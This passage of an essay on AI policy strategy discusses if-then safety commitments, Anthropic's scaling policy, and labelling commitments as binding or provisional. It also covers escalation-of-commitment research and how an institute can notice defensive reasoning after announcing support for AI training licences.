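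Keeping the work private may have made it easier to abandon. MIRI had no published results to retract and no outside allies campaigning for its particular methods. But it had also promoted the new research enthusiastically to donors and job applicants, and it still reversed itself. Its leaders may have stopped simply because they were honest about work that wasn't succeeding. One case can't settle this, and nobody knows how quickly MIRI would have stopped if it had published as it went.

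The harm from the missing scrutiny is easier to see. Outsiders couldn't point out a fatal problem in the first year, and they couldn't tell afterwards whether the methods were hopeless or MIRI had carried them out badly. Another group could repeat the mistake, or ignore an approach it might have rescued. The people who judged that the research had failed had also chosen it. They had no obvious motive to judge it too harshly, but they may have reached that verdict later than a sceptical outsider would have.

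MIRI could have kept its research private and still been accountable by asking a few outside researchers to read it every six months under a confidentiality agreement. Some risk of leaks would have remained, but informed outsiders would have regularly asked the staff why they still believed in the project.

MIRI would find its later public campaign harder to revise, as PauseAI would its demand for a pause.

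### If-then commitments

Karnofsky described another way to commit in advance and still respond to new evidence, the if-then commitment, in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a particular dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can accept the same rule, because it requires little of developers until a model has that ability.

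The first version of Anthropic's policy was a conditional commitment, and its history shows where such commitments can fail. One weak point is the condition, because test results vary by chance. Suppose a laboratory will act if a model completes at least half of 20 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent will reach that mark in about 41 percent of test runs, and one with a true rate of 55 percent will miss it in about 25 percent. With 200 tasks, both error rates fall below 10 percent.

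More tasks would not have solved Anthropic's problem, though, because it was unsure what the results meant. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

A better rule would cover unclear test results from the start. A laboratory could promise full protections if a test gives a clear warning, and a cheaper temporary measure, such as limiting the model to vetted customers, if experts can't agree within a month. It could also let an outside group decide whether the condition has been met, so that the people who would lose money from a pause don't interpret the test. Embedded evaluators could do this if they had the authority.

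The protections also have to be achievable. A promise to continue only with impossible protections is in practice a promise to stop, and the author should say so openly. If she wouldn't stop, she should say that too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and worked with Karnofsky on the original idea, suggested in 2023 that developers include an exception for competition. A company could continue if its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted the alternatives, but it would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe.

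Karnofsky now thinks this exception was based on the assumption that tests would give clearer warnings than they do. He also fears that using it would alarm nobody and teach other companies that they can drop inconvenient promises. Even so, a developer that states its exception at the outset lets others decide how far to rely on its promise, since people will plan differently for "we will pause unless a rival is close behind" than for "we will pause".

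### Drafting the institute's strategy

The director can use these lessons before she announces the bank-testing programme. For each clause she should do four things.

1. Label it as binding or provisional. She can ask who would be harmed if the institute dropped the clause without warning. If the answer is nobody, it's probably provisional.
2. Name the evidence that would change it. For a provisional clause this can be any good evidence that another method works better. For a binding one, the list should be short, and "it turned out to be expensive" should be on it only if she is willing to tell the people relying on her.
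3. Set a review date, so that nobody has to admit a mistake in order to reopen the question. A review of a binding clause can check whether the institute kept it without asking whether to keep it.
4. Say who approves a change.

Part of the result might look like this.

| Clause | Label | What would change it | Review | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every test result within 90 days | Binding | A result that would give attackers a usable method, which goes to the national cybersecurity agency first | Yearly, for compliance | The board and both partner banks |
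| Employ the test engineer for three years | Binding | Nothing short of the institute closing | None | Nobody |
| Use the current set of simulated attacks | Provisional | A model that beats all of them, or better tests from another group | Every quarter | The project lead |
| Warn the banking regulator within 48 hours if a public model succeeds in at least 50 of 100 attempts; report 30 to 49 successes as unclear and test again | Binding, with a provisional cut-off | Evidence that the simulation is much easier or harder than a real attack | Every six months | An outside specialist |

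The last clause shows why labels may have to apply to parts of a sentence. The regulator needs to know that the institute will pass on a warning, but 50 is a guess about where danger begins. If the director wants to change that number, she should do it before the next model's results come in, just as a testing team should choose its cut-off before seeing the scores.

People who approve changes to binding clauses should not gain from dropping those clauses, and preferably should not have chosen them. The banks should therefore have a vote on the publication clause, since they rely on it. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust has the least to gain commercially, but it has no vote on the text. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy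 and Long Term Benefit*, an online discussion from the policy's early days, doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check.

Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first see a change when it is already in force. The institute could also publish any proposal to loosen a binding clause 60 days before the board votes on it, along with the reasons and the objections it has received, giving critics a chance to influence the decision. Tightening a clause could take effect at once, because the people who rely on the promise rarely need protection from a stronger one.

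A long notice period slows even sensible corrections. Karnofsky reports that his revision took about a year of work, and he would like the next one to be somewhat easier. If the director has to give 60 days' notice of a change every few months, she has probably labelled too many guesses as promises. She can move some of them to the provisional list at the next review and tell the people who might have relied on them.

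## Checking for defensive reasoning after an announcement

On 1 September the director announces that the institute supports licences for training the largest AI models. In April another country publishes disappointing first results from its own licensing scheme. Its agency took eleven months over a typical application and never asked a company to change its plans. By then the director has testified in favour of licences twice, and three allied groups quote her in their leaflets. She has already committed herself, so she now needs ways to notice and weaken her urge to defend the position.

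Nobody seems to have tested such methods on organizations that publish policy positions. The nearest evidence comes from research on escalating commitment. An investor who adds money after a loss and an institute that argues harder for licences after a bad report may both be trying to show that they chose well. The comparison is loose because the investor can count her losses, while the institute may learn little from one bad year abroad about whether licences would work elsewhere.

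### Six techniques, three of which helped

Simonson and Staw (1992) started from the idea that people persist to justify their earlier choice to themselves and to others. If so, they should find it easier to stop when they feel less need to justify it. People may also persist because they weigh the decision badly, in which case better guidance should help. The table lists the six techniques that Simonson and Staw tested, as described in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* by Pala, Vriens and Vennix.

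| Technique | What participants did or heard | Resources they added after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum goals | Set target levels below which they would change policy | Less |
| Reduced threat | Heard something that eased their worries about justifying themselves | Less |
| Accountability for method | Heard that evaluators would judge how they made decisions | Less |
| Accountability for results | Heard that evaluators would judge how well their first investment worked | More |
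| Thorough weighing | Outlined the advantages and disadvantages of each option before deciding | No reduction |
| Decisions as a test of ability | Heard that their decisions were a reliable sign of their abilities | No reduction |

The two results on accountability are the least certain because Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to replicate them. FORRT lists no other attempt to replicate the study, so the evidence for the results on minimum goals and reduced threat comes mainly from the original.

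The failure of thorough weighing matters to any organization that responds to bad news by "looking at the question again carefully". Someone who has defended licences for seven months can list their advantages from memory. According to Pala and colleagues, Simonson and Staw suggested that people may need someone to point them to the right parts of a decision, since general advice to be careful did not work.

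Boulding and colleagues (1997) reached a similar conclusion with managers who had to decide whether to keep supporting a failing new product. Better information did not help, because the managers distorted it, making the launch look more successful than it was. Setting their own stopping rule also helped little, which conflicts with Simonson and Staw's result for minimum goals. Boulding and colleagues thought the managers had trouble defining an accurate rule in a complicated situation. When an informed outsider set the rule, managers distorted the new information less and were less inclined to stay with the product.

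Fox and Staw's 1979 simulation shows why reducing the threat might help. Business students played administrators. According to a seminar handout from Central European University, some had secure jobs and others did not, and some met severe resistance to their policy while others met little. Those with insecure jobs and a sceptical audience held most firmly to a failing course of action.

### From the announcement to the first bad news

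In the week of the announcement, the director can write down how she expects licences to improve safety: companies tell the agency about large training runs in advance, the agency's staff recognize a dangerous plan, and the company changes it. When the April report arrives, she can see that the agency has not shown it can recognize a dangerous plan or get a company to change it. "Licensing takes time" might excuse the eleven months, but it doesn't explain why the agency never asked for a change.

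Pala and colleagues tested something like this on students who imagined sitting on a supermarket's board. Each student wrote a paragraph in favour of a discount strategy and invested in it, on average about 760,000 of a possible million euros. They then learned that the strategy was doing badly. Students who received no further help still invested 624,000 euros. Those given a list of the factors the company should watch invested 489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors affect one another invested 433,000. Only the diagram's effect on the amount invested was clearly significant, and the two aids did not differ reliably from each other. The figures also cover only 116 of the 168 students, so they are modest evidence. The study is still relevant because the students had committed themselves in writing before the bad news, as the institute has.

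The director should also decide what result would make her withdraw her support, though the behavior of Boulding's managers suggests that she should not do this alone. The lawyer who questioned the drafters knows how long agencies normally take, and might propose that the institute drop this form of licence if, after a year, the foreign agency takes more than nine months over a typical application and has never required a change. An organization that has already announced a position without such a rule can still ask an outsider to write one before the next results come in.

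She can also plan when she will stop to think. In three experiments, Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) had people form an implementation intention, a plan that ties an action to a particular situation. Those who had planned to deliberate at a critical point were less likely to stick to a failing course, both in a standard escalation task and in a game based on poker. The director could plan, "When the foreign results arrive, I will reread the chain of reasons before I write to anyone." This seems to contradict the earlier result, in which thorough weighing failed. The timing of the thinking may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed, so the experiments can't show whether it does.

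### Making a mistake safe to admit

The director can lower the threat to her staff by telling them, before any bad news, what would happen to them if the institute changed its mind. The researcher who leads the work on licences should know that she would keep her job and move to another project. The director could ask the funder to confirm in writing that the grant would continue. If the funder refuses, she will at least know how much pressure her staff are under.

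An organization can defeat this purpose by reviewing only the projects that someone has reported as failing. McNamara and colleagues (2002), who studied lending decisions at banks, warn that people may refuse to admit failure if doing so triggers an intervention that reflects badly on them. The fixed review dates in the institute's strategy would avoid this problem if they also covered its policy positions.

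Staff will probably also watch how the director handles her own mistakes. If she misquoted a figure in her testimony, she could correct it on the institute's website under her own name. She loses little by doing this, and it shows junior researchers that a correction doesn't end a career.

### A reviewer who did not write the announcement

The director should give the April results first to someone who did not write the position. This advice goes back to *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), a study of 240 business students who gave more money to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. Bazerman and colleagues (1984) found that who made the first choice made no difference when that choice had gone well.

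Later evidence is mixed. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested in 2022 whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and FORRT's entry on the 1976 experiment lists their result as mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite field data in which a change of top managers led banks to reduce their commitment to failing courses of action. But a new manager also brings different knowledge and a different reputation to protect, so these data can't show that freedom from the old decision caused the change.

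A reviewer from outside the original team is still worth having, because the review takes little effort and she may notice things the team simply overlooked. But she needs some protection, because a junior colleague who reports to the director would share the director's stake in the position. She could send her conclusion to the board and the director at the same time, so that nobody can soften it before the board sees it.

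Finally, the director can judge her staff on how they handled the evidence. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that such accountability needs time to work and should have more effect late in a failing project than early. If that is right, the director shouldn't wait until April to introduce it. At each staff appraisal she could ask: "Which result since September counted most against licences, and what did you do with it?" If she praises only reversals, staff will learn to reverse, so an analyst who circulated the foreign report on the day it appeared and argued for keeping the position may deserve as much credit as one who argued for dropping it.

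### Signs of bolstering that an outsider can see

A journalist, funder or rival institute can't sit in on these meetings but can compare what the institute publishes before and after the bad news.

Outsiders can look for objections that have disappeared. Suppose the September paper discussed three problems with licences, including the risk that companies would train their models abroad, and the next full report mentions none of them. The institute may have since answered the objections, but a careful author would then say how. Leaflets rarely have room for objections, so outsiders should compare full reports with each other.

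An organization may also change what it counts as success. In September the institute wrote that licences would stop companies from training dangerous models. In May it praised the foreign scheme for "building a relationship between government and industry". Staw suggested in 1976 that people may distort a bad result to make it look better, and Boulding's managers did so with their product launch. The institute may have had good reasons to change its measure of success, but readers should be suspicious if it did so only after the old measure gave a bad result.

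A third sign is that the institute reads all new evidence as support. One or two favourable readings mean little. If licences work and four studies in five will come out in their favour, an honest institute has about a 26 percent chance of reporting six favourable studies in a row. An outsider learns more by asking how the institute would have read the opposite result. Suppose it says that the agency required no changes because licences made companies careful, but would have said after many changes that the agency was catching dangers. Then the number of changes was never evidence that licences work. Before the next annual report, the outsider can ask the director what number of changes would disappoint her. The outsider can also watch for excuses like those of Tetlock's political experts, who said that a failed forecast was almost right or merely early.

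Staw (1981) asked whether observers call a decision "escalation" only when it turns out badly. If the foreign scheme recovers in its third year, people may praise the same institute for its patience. A critic should therefore judge the institute by what it knew in April. It would also help to read an ally's reports the same way, because a critic who dislikes licences will find bolstering more easily in papers that support licences.

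### Scoring two statements about a pause

The complexity scale that Tetlock used in his experiments offers another comparison. Here are two invented statements about a pause in AI training.

Statement A:

> Governments must stop the training of more powerful AI models now. Nobody knows how to control these systems, and every month of training brings disaster closer. The companies that object are protecting their profits.

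Statement B:

> A pause would give researchers time to learn how to control powerful models, but it could also let developers who ignore it take the lead. Which danger is greater depends on whether governments can check who is still training. We would support a pause among countries that accept inspections, and oppose one without inspections.

Statement A scores 1 because it mentions the companies' objections only to dismiss them. A text must treat at least two viewpoints as legitimate to count as differentiated (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003, *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*). Statement A also uses "nobody" and "every", which are similar to "absolutely" and "everyone agrees", terms the scoring manual lists as possible signs of undifferentiated thinking.

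The score would rise to about 2 if the writer called a pause "probably the best of several options", because she would be admitting that alternatives exist without describing any. UBC's *Complexity Scoring Guidelines*, a set of practice answers for new scorers, treat the phrase "among other things" as a similar admission. The first sentence of statement B would score 3 by itself, because it gives two real considerations without linking them. The second sentence links them through a question that bears on both, and the third turns the answer into a rule, which brings the whole statement to about 5.

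Scorers can't just count qualifying phrases. If statement A went on, "On the other hand, some executives disagree, but nobody should listen to them," it would still score 1. According to *Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992), new scorers train for up to two weeks and qualify when they agree with an expert 85 percent of the time, or when their scores correlate with the expert's at 0.85. In studies of documents, researchers choose paragraphs at random and remove anything that would identify the source before someone else scores them. An institute that scores its own papers informally will get only rough scores, and should at least hide the dates from its scorers.

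Even an expert's score describes only the text, and its writer may have chosen a simple style to persuade people. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock report five studies that compared leaders' public and private documents. Two found the difference expected if leaders adjusted their public language for effect, and three did not. They also report that people who attack an established policy usually write more simply than those in power. During a dispute over logging in British Columbia, for example, the provincial government and its scientists wrote in more complex ways than either the environmental activists or the timber companies. A campaign group may therefore score lower than a government agency because of its role rather than because of bolstering. A fall in one organization's score between two reports of the same kind is better evidence of bolstering, though stress or a shorter deadline can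 also lower the score.

A simple statement may also be right. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock point out that moderates before the American Civil War reasoned in more complex ways than the abolitionists, and correctly predicted that the demand to end slavery could bring a terrible war, but most people today admire the abolitionists. In the 1930s Winston Churchill's view of Nazi Germany was simpler than Neville Chamberlain's, and most historians now prefer Churchill's. People choose such examples with hindsight, so the examples don't show that simple views are usually right, only that a complexity score can't settle an argument about a pause.

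Statement A's author may be right that nobody can control the next generation of models, and she may have considered every objection before writing three blunt sentences. Statement B's author may not intend to support a pause, and may have made inspections a condition because she expects governments to refuse them. An outsider could ask A's author what would persuade her that a model is controllable, and B's author what kind of inspection would be enough. The outsider would learn more about their openness to evidence from the answers than from the difference between a 1 and a 5.

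### Allies who need to rely on the position

The institute's allies may dislike all this. They have told legislators that the institute supports licences, and a partner who reopens the question every quarter can ruin a campaign. Research gives them some support. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people and concludes that decision makers who escalate their commitment are both trusted and trustworthy. Lerner also wrote the 1999 review of accountability with Tetlock, so she is aware of the dangers of defensiveness. An institute that drops a failing position quickly may lose some trust even when it is right to drop it.

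The director can reduce this problem by updating her estimate often but changing her position only when the estimate moves a lot. Suppose she adopts a position when she is at least 70 percent confident in it and withdraws it only if her confidence falls below 50 percent. Over five quarters, her confidence in licences is 72, 66, 71, 64 and 69 percent. With a single cut-off of 67 percent, she would have reversed herself four times. With two thresholds she never does, and anyone who asks can still learn that her confidence has fallen.

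The drawback of the gap is that the institute will sometimes support a policy it would no longer adopt from scratch. She should make the gap wide for positions on which allies have spent money and staff time, and narrow for those that nobody relies on. The figures won't cover every event, so if she learns, for example, that a licensing agency leaked a company's model to criminals, she shouldn't wait for the next quarterly review to reconsider.

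Allies are also likely to mind being surprised more than they mind a change of position. The director can publish her review dates, so that a coalition planning a June campaign knows the institute will look at the evidence in April. If she then decides to withdraw, she should tell the allies once she has decided, before she tells the press. If she consulted them earlier, they would urge her to stay, and she would be weighing the foreign results in front of the people she least wants to disappoint.

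Public doubt will sometimes help the companies that oppose licences, and some allies will say it always does. But the coalition also hurts its cause if it persuades a legislature to copy a failing scheme, and opponents can read the foreign report too. The director can offer to keep working with the coalition on a better version of the law, such as one that gives the agency a deadline and its own engineers. That offer is more believable if she makes it in April than if she waits until a newspaper asks why the institute ignored the results.
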